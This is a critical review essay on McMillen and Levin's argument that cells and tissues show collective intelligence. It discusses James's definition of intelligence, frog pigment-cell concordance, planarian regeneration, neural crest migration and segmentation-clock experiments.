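# McMillen and Levin on collective intelligence across biological scales

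## What McMillen and Levin claim

Collective intelligence is problem-solving by a whole whose parts can themselves solve smaller problems. Familiar examples are beehives, ant and termite colonies, flocks of birds and schools of fish. In March 2024, Patrick McMillen and Michael Levin, two biologists at Tufts University, applied the idea to cells and tissues in *Collective intelligence*, an article in the journal *Communications Biology*. They argue that the cells of an embryo work together much as the members of a swarm do, that a brain is a collective of the same general sort, and that "all intelligences appear to be made of parts".

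McMillen and Levin's article is a perspective, a type of paper that reviews published experiments and proposes a way to interpret them. It reports no new experiments. Several of the experiments it reviews come from Levin's own laboratory, and the interpretation grew out of his earlier papers. McMillen and Levin treat whether a system is intelligent and whether it is collective as separate questions. This distinction is useful because a group can act together without solving a problem, as iron filings do when they line up around a magnet.

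### James's magnet and his lovers

McMillen and Levin define intelligence, in their own words, as a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means, an idea they credit to the American psychologist William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James compares iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card that covers its poles, and never travel round the edge. Romeo wants Juliet as the filings want the magnet, but if a wall stands between them he climbs over it or finds another way. James also compares air bubbles, which rise through water and lodge under an upturned jar, with a frog, which swims back down from under the same jar until it finds the rim. "Again the fixed end, the varying means!" he writes. From these comparisons he draws his "mark and criterion" of mentality, the pursuit of future ends together with a choice of means.

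McMillen and Levin's paraphrase keeps the behaviour James described but drops his explanation of it. In James's account, an intelligent agent reaches its end because an idea of that future end helps determine what it does. McMillen and Levin do not require such an idea, and they make his criterion a matter of degree. James also offers little support for attributing intelligence to embryos. He lists "the processes of development" among the useful performances that most people suppose to be automatic, and he takes the brain to be the one immediate bodily condition of mental life.

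Physiologists in James's day tested for intelligence in the spinal cord by altering the machinery. When they put acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. If they then amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one. James left open whether this proved anything about the frog's mind. McMillen and Levin want biologists to test tissues in a very similar way, by changing the machinery and checking whether the result stays the same.

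### Problem spaces and competent parts

Levin explains what a detour would be for an embryo by using the idea of a problem space, the set of states a system can move through in pursuit of a goal. For an animal looking for food, the states are places. For a cell, they may be physiological states or patterns of gene activity. For a group of cells building a body, the problem space is morphospace, whose points are possible body shapes. When a flatworm is cut in half, each half begins at an abnormal point in morphospace. Its cells grow and rearrange until they have made a whole worm, and then they stop. The shape at which they stop is the target morphology.

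In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, a later defence of the programme, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) acknowledge that problem spaces are "observer-defined", meaning that a researcher has to choose them. "Navigation" in morphospace remains a figure of speech until the researcher specifies which features of a body count as its axes and how to measure distance along them.

The cells doing the building are competent parts, in that each one senses, acts and corrects errors toward its own local goals. Levin calls the whole arrangement the multiscale competency architecture. It consists of nested levels of organization, from molecular networks through cells and organs to swarms, and each level solves problems in its own problem space. A higher level does not need to direct every move of the level below, because it can change which actions are easy for its parts. McMillen and Levin favour the language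 of physics and describe this as deforming the parts' energy landscape. Similarly, a city can redirect traffic by raising the toll on one bridge, without controlling individual cars.

Their clearest example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Cells in the paw touch the lever and cells in the gut take up the nutrients, but no cell has both experiences. The rat as a whole associates the two, which it can do only because its cells exchange signals. Levin calls signalling that makes this possible "cognitive glue". In the rat's behaviour, the glue is the electrical activity of neurons. McMillen and Levin hypothesize that neurons took over a much older form of bioelectric signalling, in which ordinary cells communicate through voltage differences across their membranes and the flow of ions, and that this signalling first served to build bodies.

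### The perceptual field

McMillen and Levin extend James's idea to groups by introducing the perceptual field, the region of space and time that an agent can survey for alternative paths to its goal. They illustrate it with a three-part drawing. A bar magnet moves toward another magnet until an obstacle in the direct path stops it. An intelligent agent in the same position keeps surveying its surroundings and finds a way round. A group of such agents surveys a larger area, and a member that finds a route can share it with the rest. They argue that the group's field also extends further in time, because its greater computing capacity lets it draw on more of the past and anticipate more of the future.

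McMillen and Levin return to James's example of the magnet. They credit it with simple goal-directed behaviour but not intelligence. James thought it had neither, because he saw the end of its motion as a "mere passive result" of what pushes it.

The drawing illustrates a hypothesis and contains no measurements. Its boldest claim is that the perceptual field grows as the collective grows. That can hold only if members pass information to one another in usable form, and past some size they may not. McMillen and Levin themselves cite a 2019 paper on fish by Ward and Webster, *Mid-sized groups perform best in a collective decision task in sticklebacks*.

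The perceptual field is easy to confuse with the cognitive light cone, a term from Levin's other work for the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. The 2024 article even uses the phrase "perceptual cone" at one point. If two drivers have the same destination and only one has a map, the map enlarges that driver's perceptual field by revealing more routes, but it doesn't change the driver's light cone. A driver who sets out to cross a continent in a month has a larger light cone than one crossing town in an afternoon, whether or not either has a map.

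### The argument

Put as a chain of premises, the case runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means when circumstances change.
2. Cells and tissues have some of this ability.
3. Groups of cells extend it, because their members share information and so survey more space and time.
4. Brains are groups of cells too, and no sharp line separates them from looser collectives such as ant colonies.
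5. So the tools of behavioural science should help scientists to understand and control living systems at every scale.

The conclusion is about tools, so it is easier to test than any statement about what it is to have a mind. It is also more informative than the slogan about parts, since everything larger than an elementary particle, including a magnet, consists of parts. The claim about parts would be interesting if the parts were competent and the whole solved problems they could not.

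Much of this predates 2024. Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended "cognition all the way down" in a 2020 essay. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) opens by stating that all known cognitive agents are collective intelligences, and it already treats the building of a body as the behaviour of a swarm of cells. Falandays and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *All Intelligence Is Collective Intelligence*. McMillen and Levin add the perceptual field. Unlike the broader manifestos, they also argue separately that a system is intelligent and that its intelligence is collective. They do this for two of their main examples, the migrating cells that help to form the face and the cellular clock that divides the embryo's trunk into segments.

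### Do the first premises hold?

McMillen and Levin's short definition of intelligence is too broad as worded. A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl rolls to the bottom, so it reaches the same end by many paths, but it is not intelligent. Romeo and the frog can temporarily move away from the goal in order to reach it, which the marble cannot do. Levin's 2022 paper defines intelligence as competency at navigating a space toward desirable regions without getting trapped in local minima, which are spots better than their immediate surroundings but short of the goal. The clause about local minima excludes the marble and the filings behind their card. McMillen and Levin leave it out, though their drawing of the agent going round an obstacle implies it.

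McMillen and Levin support the premise that cells and tissues have this ability with what they consider an ideal case, tadpoles whose facial organs are in the wrong places. These tadpoles still become normal frogs because their eyes, jaws and other structures move along unusual paths toward their normal positions. This is good evidence that the same end can be reached by different means, but weaker evidence that anything surveys alternatives. McMillen and Levin describe the movements as reducing the distance between the present face and the normal one, and the marble also reduces its distance from the bottom of the bowl. The case would be closer to James's frog if the face had to become less normal before it could become normal, and did so.

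Chis-Ciure and Levin mention a closer case. When experimenters make cells much larger than normal, a developing animal can form a structure by bending the internal skeleton of one giant cell, where it would ordinarily use many cells. It reaches the same result by a different kind of means, much as when the left foot does the right foot's job.

So there is a case for using the word "intelligence" in McMillen and Levin's thin sense. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026), which reviews the parallel dispute over plants, accepts "intelligence" as a limited functional term for flexible problem-solving but applies a stricter standard to cognition. The review requires a candidate for minimal cognition to regulate itself flexibly as a whole organism, with earlier states or acquired information changing its later responses. Adaptive developmental plasticity alone does not qualify.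 By that standard, the tadpole's face could count as intelligent but not cognitive, and claims that tissues "remember" or "decide" would need separate evidence.

### A criterion for cognitive words

McMillen and Levin anticipate the objection that cells are only following chemistry. They answer that the same is true of brains, since any human act, examined closely enough, consists of particles obeying physical law. They judge a cognitive description by whether it helps scientists in ways the chemical description does not. They name two benefits, better prediction and control of the system, and new discoveries or research programmes. They give more weight to new discoveries, because a known effect can always be described afterwards in chemical terms.

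In his 2022 paper, Levin turns this into an engineering scale, which he calls the axis of persuadability. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its hardware. A thermostat needs only a new set point. An animal will respond to rewards and punishments, and a person may respond to an argument. Experiments determine where a system belongs on the scale, and the right place is the one that gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. Treating a thermostat as though it had hopes would be a mistake by this measure, because it wouldn't help anyone predict or control the thermostat.

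The criterion is a sensible guard against loose talk, and James would probably have liked it, since he thought some vagueness about the limits of the mental was good for a young science if it proved fruitful. But McMillen and Levin go further, writing that if tools designed for brains lead to fruitful research on bacterial colonies or regenerating tissue, scientists must consider those systems genuine subjects of the behavioural sciences. Usefulness alone does not establish this. Mathematicians have modelled the spread of rumours with equations adapted from epidemics, but that does not make rumours viruses. It is also hard to credit the cognitive vocabulary with a discovery, because one has to show that biologists using ordinary terms such as feedback and signalling would have been slower to make it, and historical examples rarely include that comparison.

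### The critics

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to three critics of the wider programme, and the replies show what the argument can and cannot carry.

The philosopher Fred Adams objected in 2018 that advocates of cognition in cells and plants stretch words such as "learning" and "memory" beyond what psychologists mean by them. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, he holds that real cognition requires representations, which are internal states that are about something. He requires that these states can be wrong and can present the same thing under different aspects, as one can think of Venus as the morning star or as the evening star.

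Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with evidence from flatworms. A stable voltage pattern in the worm's body determines how many heads it will grow if someone cuts it, and experimenters can rewrite the pattern without changing the worm's present anatomy. The pattern therefore concerns a state that does not yet exist, which partly meets James's demand for an "idea of the yet unrealized end". It is less clear whether this answers Adams. A two-head pattern in a one-headed worm looks more like a shopping list for items not yet in the basket than like a mistaken belief. Chis-Ciure and Levin do say that developing tissues also make errors in reading such patterns, which is closer to what Adams wants. On aspects, they reply that the patterns are arbitrary signs which cells interpret, but that is a different property and does not meet the Venus requirement. The 2024 argument can survive this because its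 definition of intelligence never mentions representation, but the stronger vocabulary of memory and decision is more vulnerable to the objection.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor draws on evolutionary biology in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (2022), arguing that scientists should identify cognitive abilities across species by descent, as they do body parts. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk express the same evolved trait despite looking and working differently, while two traits that seem alike may be unrelated. A definition by function alone, such as "combining information from several sources and acting on it", leaves out this history and the inherited structures, and Figdor calls ascriptions of cognition made this way "freewheeling".

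The reply is that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which methods of interacting with it work, relative to an observer, and that demonstrated usefulness constrains such claims. Figdor's text suggests that she and Levin are partly talking past each other. She writes that she does not aim to argue against basal cognition, the research programme that looks for simple forms of cognition throughout life. In a note she places Levin among those who apply cybernetics, the general theory of control and feedback, to living things, and she directs her main discussion at a different camp, which starts from evolution. But McMillen and Levin do make evolutionary claims. They say they are investigating "plesiomorphic" versions of decision-making, meaning versions inherited from an ancestor, and they suggest that neurons took over strategies from earlier cells. Figdor's demand applies in full to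 these claims, and meeting it requires evidence of common descent, not just evidence that a cognitive description is useful.

The remaining objection is empirical. In *Where Association Ends*, Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on associative learning, in which an organism comes to connect two events, as Pavlov's dogs connected a signal with food. They found growing evidence of it in many groups of invertebrates, but no adequate evidence in plants or in single-celled protists, despite more than a century of experiments on paramecia and amoebae. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome the correction and concede that the experiments are hard. They add that no clear boundary divides simple learning from cognition.

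Newer work has made the negative verdict less secure. Gershman and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, revisited Beatrice Gelber's neglected conditioning experiments on *Paramecium* and argued that the old criticisms of her findings are open to reinterpretation. Everyone in this dispute accepts habituation, the simpler kind of learning in which a response fades with repetition. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes it in *Stentor*, a pond-dwelling single cell that contracts when jolted but stops doing so after repeated jolts. A 2026 preprint from Harvard also reports associative learning in *Stentor*, according to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes the evidence as highly suggestive and the question as still open, which is about right.

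The debate over whether single cells can learn associations matters less to McMillen and Levin's claim than its intensity suggests. A competent part has to sense, act and correct errors, and a cell can do that without associative learning. McMillen and Levin do say that small gene-regulatory circuits can support conditioning, but the demonstration that Chis-Ciure and Levin describe comes from computer models. It shows that such circuits could learn, but doesn't show that they do so in a living cell.

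### What the authors leave out

McMillen and Levin set two limits on their thesis. They make no claim about first-person experience in unconventional collectives, such as the tissue of a regenerating flatworm. They also don't claim that groups of cells have cognitive abilities of the same degree as people, since their interest is in early and much simpler forms of those abilities. Writing with Chis-Ciure, Levin also makes no claims about consciousness, but adds that scientists should take the possibility of it outside brains seriously, to whatever extent it tracks measurable features that brains share with other tissues.

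In 2026 Levin also proposed that non-physical patterns, comparable to mathematical truths, help shape bodies and minds. The 2024 argument does not depend on this proposal.

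## Cells that reach one decision together

McMillen and Levin treat concordance as the main sign of a collective decision. Concordance means that all the cells in a region or an animal agree on one outcome, even when chance decides which outcome. Suppose a drug turns 70% of a batch of tadpoles abnormally dark. Biologists see that seven tadpoles in ten have changed all over and the other three look entirely normal. If each pigment cell changed independently with a probability of 70%, nearly every tadpole would be a patchwork. Even with only twenty pigment cells per animal, fewer than one tadpole in a thousand would change completely (0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008). McMillen and Levin compare the all-or-nothing result to a biased coin toss in which all of an animal's tissues are "linked to the same coin".

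### How many embryos?

An early bird embryo is a flat sheet of thousands of cells, the blastoderm, which normally builds one body. Scratching the sheet divides it into islands, and until the scratches heal, the cells on one island receive no signals from the others. Each island then organizes its own embryo, and the result is twins or triplets, which may be joined together. All the islands carry the same genes, so McMillen and Levin conclude that the number of individuals depends on which cells can exchange signals during a short period of development, and is not fixed in advance by genes.

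Cells can fail to agree at the border between conjoined twins, who often have organs on the wrong side. McMillen and Levin attribute this to the cells between the two bodies, which could belong to the left side of one twin or the right side of the other and do not always develop correctly for either.

The scratching experiment is good evidence that cells produce an embryo jointly, but the signalling between them could be quite simple. If a developing embryo gave off a substance that stopped others from forming nearby, an intact sheet would produce one embryo and a scratched sheet would produce several, without any cell detecting the number of embryos.

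### Frog pigment cells

The best-measured case comes from tadpoles of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, whose pigment cells, or melanocytes, are normally round and few in number. In *Transmembrane potential of GlyCl-expressing instructor cells induces a neoplastic-like conversion of melanocytes*, Blackiston, Adams and colleagues (2010) depolarized a different, sparse population of cells, which carry a chloride channel called GlyCl. Depolarizing them reduced the voltage difference across their membranes. The melanocytes then multiplied too fast, grew long branches and invaded tissues where they do not belong, much as melanoma cells do, although nobody had damaged their DNA or exposed them to a carcinogen. The depolarized cells became known as "instructor cells" because they changed the behaviour of other cells at a considerable distance.

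Serotonin carries the signal. Depolarization acts through a transporter protein to make more serotonin collect outside the cells, which leads to the change in the melanocytes. The trigger appears to be the voltage itself. According to Tufts Now's *Bioelectrical Signals Turn Stem Cells' Progeny Cancerous* (2010), the team got similar results with several other methods of changing the voltage, so the effect did not depend on GlyCl or on ivermectin, the antiparasitic drug they had used to open that channel. A dataset description on OmicsDI, a catalogue of biological data, adds that the process involves pituitary cells that secrete MSH, a hormone that stimulates pigment cells. *Bioelectric regulation of innate immune system function* places MSH after serotonin in the sequence.

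In *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models*, Lobo, Lobikin and Levin (2017) report that about 1% of untreated tadpoles convert to the melanoma-like form, compared with about 98% of those treated with ivermectin. Drugs that interfere with steps in the serotonin pathway each produce a characteristic rate in between. None of the dozens of treatments tried had produced a partly converted animal, and depolarizing just a few cells could convert melanocytes throughout the body.

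Lobo and colleagues worked with a model that Lobikin and others had published in 2015. A machine-learning program had started from the known parts of the pathway and the results of 20 experiments, then filled in missing components, interactions and numerical settings until the model reproduced the observed rates. Seven further experiments served as a check. The model consists of 14 equations for quantities such as the activity of a serotonin receptor or the degree of conversion. Each quantity responds to others along saturating curves called Hill functions and decays at a set rate. Each also undergoes small random changes, so identical starting conditions can lead to different results. In 100 simulations of an untreated embryo, 99 settled at normal pigmentation and one at high conversion.

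Lobo's team then searched the model for a treatment that would produce something in between. They simulated every combination of up to three reagents, 576 experiments in all, and ran each one 100 times. Only one combination ended clearly between the extremes. It consisted of altanserin, which blocks a serotonin receptor; reserpine, which blocks the protein that packs serotonin into storage vesicles; and a permanently active form of CREB, a protein that turns genes on. McMillen and Levin mistakenly call the CREB ingredient a "dominant negative" construct, a term for a protein that blocks the normal one. The team gave the combination to real embryos, with these results:

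| Outcome | Predicted by the model | Observed in 167 tadpoles |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25% | 24% |
| Partly converted | 75% | 22% |
| Fully converted | 0% | 54% |

In the comparison groups, 99% of 258 control animals were normal, and 97% of 313 animals treated with ivermectin converted.

A model had predicted how to produce the roughly 37 partly converted tadpoles, the first in almost a decade of work on this pathway. That prediction succeeded, but the model also predicted that no tadpoles would convert fully, and over half did. Lobo and colleagues suggest that full conversion might have been a temporary stage, but they would have had to keep the tadpoles alive longer to check.

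A more basic limitation is that the model represents conversion as a single number for the whole embryo. It can describe an embryo that is a quarter converted, but it cannot distinguish a slight change in every melanocyte from a complete change in some and none in others, which is what the real tadpoles showed. The model therefore assumes that the cells change together and cannot explain why they do.

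The patchiness may also simply reflect where the CREB construct went, because the experimenters injected it into one cell of a 32-cell embryo and only part of the body received it. They point out that the same injection without the drugs fully converts about 45% of animals. Partial delivery therefore doesn't always produce a patchy tadpole, but it might when two drugs are disrupting the serotonin signals that normally spread the effect.

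An independent group in Chile has since reproduced the darkening. Catrupay-Valdebenito, Burgos and colleagues (2026), in *Ivermectin exposition during neurulation induces neural tube defects and neuromuscular alterations*, exposed embryos to ivermectin for seven hours and later counted the melanocytes between the tadpoles' eyes. The average rose from 68 in controls to 96 at 1 micromolar and 118 at 10 micromolar. This gradual rise is compatible with all-or-none conversion, because more animals could have converted at the higher dose. If each group consisted of five tadpoles, the average pigmented area at the lower dose and its margin of error are almost exactly what three normal tadpoles and two fully dark ones would give. The cell counts, however, vary less than they should in such a mixture. Results for individual tadpoles would show whether conversion was all-or-none.

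Catrupay-Valdebenito and colleagues also doubt that ivermectin acts through GlyCl, and favour a calcium-permeable channel called P2X4. They argue that an effect through GlyCl should have appeared at 0.1 micromolar, and none did. But they also cite 0.39 micromolar as the concentration at which ivermectin has half its maximum effect on glycine channels, close to the 0.51 micromolar they measured for pigmentation. If they are right about P2X4, biologists will need a new account of how ivermectin starts the process, but will still need to explain the agreement among melanocytes.

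### One head or two

McMillen and Levin argue that cells at a wound in a planarian, a flatworm that regenerates, cannot decide locally whether to build a head or a tail. When someone cuts a worm in two, the cells at the cut build a tail on the front piece and a head on the rear piece. Biologists often explain the placing of heads and tails by a chemical gradient, in which cells respond to the local concentration of a signalling molecule, but McMillen and Levin point out that the cells on either side of the cut had been neighbours at practically the same concentration. They argue that these cells need signals from the rest of the fragment about which way the wound faces and which structures are still present.

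If each cell had a distinct front and back, it could in principle respond differently to losing a neighbour on one side or the other, so "cannot" is too strong for the direction of the wound. But this would not reveal whether the fragment still had a head, so the argument holds for that part of the information.

Voltage helps determine where a planarian fragment grows a head. In a normal fragment, the end that will become the head is depolarized. The drug SCH28080 prevents this and produces headless worms, while ivermectin depolarizes both ends and produces two-headed worms. In the two-headed worms, the middle of the body has the same voltage as the future head of a normal fragment, but no head grows there. McMillen and Levin infer that heads form where the tissue is most depolarized relative to the rest of the fragment, whatever the absolute voltage. However, the middle of the fragment has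 no wound, and planarians ordinarily regrow heads at wounds, which weakens the comparison. McMillen and Levin also cite a similar finding in the developing frog brain, where gene activity depends on the voltage difference between regions and not on the voltage of any one cell.

A 2017 experiment by Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues produced the flatworm result most like the tadpoles' coin toss. They treated worms with octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the pores through which neighbouring cells exchange ions and small molecules. According to the Allen Institute, 25% of the worms grew two heads and 72% grew one. The one-headed worms seemed unaffected, but when the researchers cut them up, the pieces produced two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio as before. McMillen and Levin report the reverse ratio, with two-headed worms in the majority. Durant describes the voltage gradients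 as "a kind of pattern memory".

Fragments of the same worm can turn out differently, so chance determines the outcome separately in each one. Within a fragment, though, the cells at one wound all build a head or all build a tail, and McMillen and Levin say they never build a mixture.

### Left sides, right sides and extra eyes

Cells may all make the same decision within one part of an animal but not across the whole animal. In a normal chick embryo, cells on the left of a structure called Hensen's node switch on the gene *Sonic hedgehog*, and cells on the right do not. When experimenters disturb the voltage gradient that precedes this, some embryos switch the gene on only on the right, and others switch it on on both sides. Cells on the same side of the node still match one another, but the disturbance can leave the heart and other organs in the wrong places.

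McMillen and Levin know of only one treatment that breaks this agreement. It reduces signalling by VANGL, part of the system that makes cells line up in the same direction as their neighbours. The embryos then show a speckled pattern of gene activity, as though each cell on the same side had independently become "left" or "right" at random. The experiment also confirms that researchers can detect disagreement between cells when it occurs.

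Voltage can start the building of a whole organ. When experimenters inject frog embryos with RNA for certain potassium channels, eyes may form in odd places, including on the gut. The RNA only sets up a voltage similar to the one that normally marks the eye's position in the head, and the cells then build the eye through their own development. If the channel reaches only a few cells, they often recruit untreated neighbours, and together they form a lens of normal size. A large region of induced eye tissue breaks up into several eyes of normal size. Sometimes the surrounding tissue suppresses the process and no eye forms.

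McMillen and Levin compare the recruitment to the way ants call in helpers for a large task. Among the cases in which experimenters change a tissue's fate, the eye comes closest to James's definition of intelligence, because groups that start with different numbers of treated cells can reach the same end.

### Agreement without intelligence

Levin attributes this kind of agreement to cognitive glue, and *Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023) describes how it works. Ion channels and pumps give each cell a voltage. Gap junctions let current pass between neighbours, so a change in one cell affects the next. Voltage also drives the movement of signalling molecules such as serotonin. Many channels and gap junctions respond to voltage, so the network can amplify or resist a change. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (Levin, 2024) adds that chemical and mechanical signals very likely play similar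 roles. Levin concentrates on bioelectricity because neuroscientists have already developed ways to study and manipulate it.

These ingredients can make cells agree without anything like deliberation. *Bioelectric memory*, a modelling study, identifies combinations of ion channels that allow a single cell to rest at either of two voltages. If gap junctions joined many such cells, current would flow between any two at different voltages, pulling an outlier's voltage toward that of its neighbours. With strong enough coupling, the whole tissue would settle at one of the two voltages, and small random fluctuations could determine which. Similarly, as a tiny grain of iron cools, each atom tends to line up with its neighbours, so the whole grain becomes magnetized in a single, random direction.

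Cells can also all respond the same way without influencing one another, because they receive the same signal. In the tadpoles, that signal could be MSH from the pituitary. If the chance event happened in the pituitary or before it, and the blood then carried MSH to every melanocyte, the melanocytes would only be responding to the hormone. The tadpole would still have responded as a unit, but its melanocytes would not have reached the decision together.

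Concordance shows that cells are not choosing independently, and if there is also evidence that they signal to each other, it strongly suggests a collective process. It doesn't show intelligence in James's sense, which requires a fixed end. In the experiments on pigment cells and two-headed worms, the end varies at random, and the cells are as concordant when the result is harmful as when it is normal.

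McMillen and Levin also conclude that choosing an outcome and binding all the cells to it are distinct functions, with mechanisms that experimenters can separate. Most treatments change how often tadpoles convert but not whether the cells within each tadpole agree, whereas the three-part treatment and the loss of VANGL disrupt agreement among cells. This suggests two different drug targets for controlling tissue.

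So far, experimenters can change the choice that a tadpole's cells make without breaking the cells' agreement, but they have not shown the reverse. The three-part treatment broke the agreement, but it also converted three-quarters of the animals at least partly. A cleaner test would start with a drug that fully converts half of all tadpoles, then add a second treatment. About half of all melanocytes would still have to be converted, but the converted cells would have to be distributed at random among the animals.

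Even a clean separation between choice and agreement would not show that the cells are intelligent, because the two are also separable in the iron grain. A weak magnetic field changes the odds that the grain will end up pointing north, and heating it destroys the agreement among its atoms. The three-part treatment was predicted by a model of ordinary chemical kinetics, not by describing the cells as making decisions. The idea of looking for a way to break the agreement may owe more to that description.

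### Half the stem cells from another species

McMillen and Levin propose an experiment whose result, they say, no existing model can predict. Planarians rebuild themselves with stem cells called neoblasts. An experimenter would take a planarian from a round-headed species, kill half of its neoblasts with radiation, replace them with neoblasts from a flat-headed species, and then cut off the head. The new head might match one of the two species or have an intermediate shape. It might also keep changing, as each set of neoblasts remodelled it toward its own species' head shape.

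They present this as a thought experiment and give no result. Later in 2024, Levin made the same point about "frogolotls", mixtures of frog and axolotl cells. Young axolotls have forelegs and young tadpoles do not, and biologists who know both genomes still cannot predict whether the mixture would have legs.

Genes alone may not determine the shape of the flatworm's head. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, experimenters beheaded *Girardia dorotocephala* flatworms and temporarily blocked their gap junctions with octanol. Some regrew heads shaped like those of three other species, and their brains changed shape correspondingly, although their genes were normal. If one species' cells can build another's head, transplanted neoblasts might build the head of the host species. The proposed design would favour that outcome, because the rest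 of the body would still belong to the round-headed host. Transplanting neoblasts in both directions would show whether the head's shape depends on the host or whether one species' neoblasts always determine it.

An intermediate head would be harder to interpret. It could mean that all the cells had converged on one compromise shape, or that each half was building its own shape and the two averaged out. Experimenters would have to track each species' cells within the growing head to tell which had happened.

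## Groups that can do what their members cannot

Agreement among cells is not enough to show collective intelligence, so McMillen and Levin apply two separate tests to the neural crest and the segmentation clock. A tissue counts as intelligent if it reaches its normal result despite an obstacle. Its intelligence counts as collective if its cells lose some ability when they are on their own.

### The neural crest

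The neural crest is a group of embryonic cells that forms along the edge of the future nervous system and migrates through the body. These cells give rise to melanocytes, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and much of the face's tissue. Cells bound for the face normally travel from the embryo's back toward its belly and fill a series of bulges called branchial arches. When experimenters remove the cells that would have filled one arch, crest cells from nearby arches or the opposite side of the head move in and fill it. McMillen and Levin consider this intelligent because the cells leave their usual route and the face still forms correctly. They add that axolotls with too many or too few crest cells can compensate, and that mouse crest cells grafted into a chick embryo find their way through the developing face and form teeth.

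McMillen and Levin argue that a crest cell changes course because it can draw on the perceptual field of the whole group, which takes in a vacant arch that the cell would have missed alone. The rerouting doesn't establish this, because crest cells that merely repelled one another would also spread into any gap. An experimenter could put a single crest cell beside an empty arch and see whether it turned in. If it did, the rest of the group would have contributed only by leaving the arch empty.

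Grafts provide the evidence that the crest is collective. Cells at different positions along the head switch on different Hox genes, which mark their place from front to back. A single cell moved to a new position loses its original Hox pattern and adopts that of its new neighbours, but a group of cells moved in the same way keeps its original pattern. McMillen and Levin interpret this as longer memory, because the group keeps its Hox pattern, a trace of an earlier signal, after a single cell would have lost it. In their terms, the group's perceptual field reaches further into the past.

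This is a difference between a group and its members, but a very simple rule could produce it. If each cell matched the majority of the cells it touches, a lone transplanted cell would take on the host's pattern, while a cell inside a graft would keep its own because other graft cells surround it.

The group's longer memory also fits poorly with James's definition. A single cell adapts to its new circumstances, while the group keeps the identity of a place it has left. McMillen and Levin see this as a benefit in a noisy embryo, where cells should not change identity with every stray signal. That is reasonable, but it is an argument for the group's stability, and the rerouting was supposed to show flexibility.

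### The segmentation clock

The trunk of a vertebrate embryo divides into blocks called somites, which later give rise to the vertebrae, ribs and attached muscles. They form in sequence from a strip of unsegmented tissue, the presomitic mesoderm. A new pair appears every 30 minutes in zebrafish, 90 minutes in chickens, two and a half hours in mice and five hours in humans, according to the review *In vitro systems* (Diaz‐Cuadros and Pourquie, 2021).

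The timing comes from genes that switch on and off in a cycle. In the simplest model, a gene makes a protein that shuts the same gene down. The protein takes time to build up, so the gene stays on too long, then switches off until the protein has broken down, and starts again. Diaz‐Cuadros and Pourquie caution that such loops cannot explain the whole mechanism. The cycle slows as cells mature, which puts them progressively out of phase along the strip. Gene activity therefore appears to sweep toward the head in waves, like a row of lamps flashing one after another, although no signal travels. Neighbouring cells keep in step through Notch, a signalling system between cells in contact.

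McMillen and Levin base their case for intelligence on how tissue responds to changes in shape. When researchers let tissue from a mouse embryo's tail spread into a flat disc on a dish, the waves became rings that moved outward from the centre, and segments formed around the rim. McMillen and Levin treat coordinated oscillation and segmentation as the tissue's goals, and the change from a three-dimensional tube to a flat sheet as the obstacle. The tissue also formed a new pattern. Signals that are normally strongest at the tail end became strongest at the centre of the disc, so the disc's radius corresponded to the embryo's long axis.

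Still, the flattened tissue may have been following its usual local rule. One rule can give orderly results in different shapes, just as the same stone sends waves along a canal and makes rings in a pond. McMillen and Levin also mention zebrafish embryos whose oscillations recover after a chemical disrupts them, but they concede that surrounding tissues might impose the recovery.

McMillen and Levin cite several results as evidence that the oscillation is collective. Cells stop oscillating when separated and start again when brought together. Normal cells placed in mutant fish that have no working clock switch on the clock gene *her1*, but its activity does not cycle. Cells grafted into tissue at a different point in the cycle synchronise with their new neighbours, which McMillen and Levin attribute to the neighbours' "expanded memory and predictive power".

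### Zebrafish cells on their own

McMillen and Levin cite *Persistence, period and precision of autonomous cellular oscillators* (Webb, Lengyel and colleagues, 2016) for the claim that separated cells stop oscillating, but that paper's main finding is close to the opposite. Webb's team filmed cells from the tailbuds of zebrafish for ten hours, with a fluorescent tag on the clock protein Her1. In serum alone, a typical cell pulsed twice and faded. When the team added Fgf8, a signalling protein plentiful in the tailbud, the typical cell completed five cycles. Of 189 tagged cells that survived without touching another cell, 147 pulsed at least twice. The cells might still have influenced one another through the fluid they shared, so the team also put single cells in separate wells. The ten that could be followed completed a median of five cycles.

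McMillen and Levin call the rescue by Fgf partial and suggest that the protein mimics the effect of crowding. In an embryo, Fgf comes from other cells, so a zebrafish cell may well depend on them. But a constant supply of Fgf has no rhythm for the cell to copy, so it only keeps the cell's own clock running.

In *Cell-autonomous timing drives the vertebrate segmentation clock's wave pattern*, Rohde, Bercowsky-Rama and colleagues (2024) later cultured cells from the rear quarter of the presomitic mesoderm without serum or added signalling molecules. The 174 cells produced an average of 4.4 pulses before stopping, compared with 3.4 for similar cells tracked inside embryos. Successive cycles lengthened 81% of the time in the dish and 79% of the time in the embryo. The cells also stopped pulsing at about the time they switched on a marker of segment formation, as they do in the animal. A single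 cell can therefore slow and stop in the way that produces the tissue's waves.

Rohde's team propose that each cell has an internal timer that starts when the cell leaves the tailbud. The timer doesn't count cycles, since cells without two essential clock genes switched on the segment marker after 305 minutes on average, against 281 minutes for normal cells, a difference well within the spread of either group. Adding Fgf8 lengthened the programme from 4.0 to 6.4 pulses. Removing a cell from the tailbud seems to start the timer, so some of the cells that faded early in Webb's serum experiment may have been finishing their normal programme.

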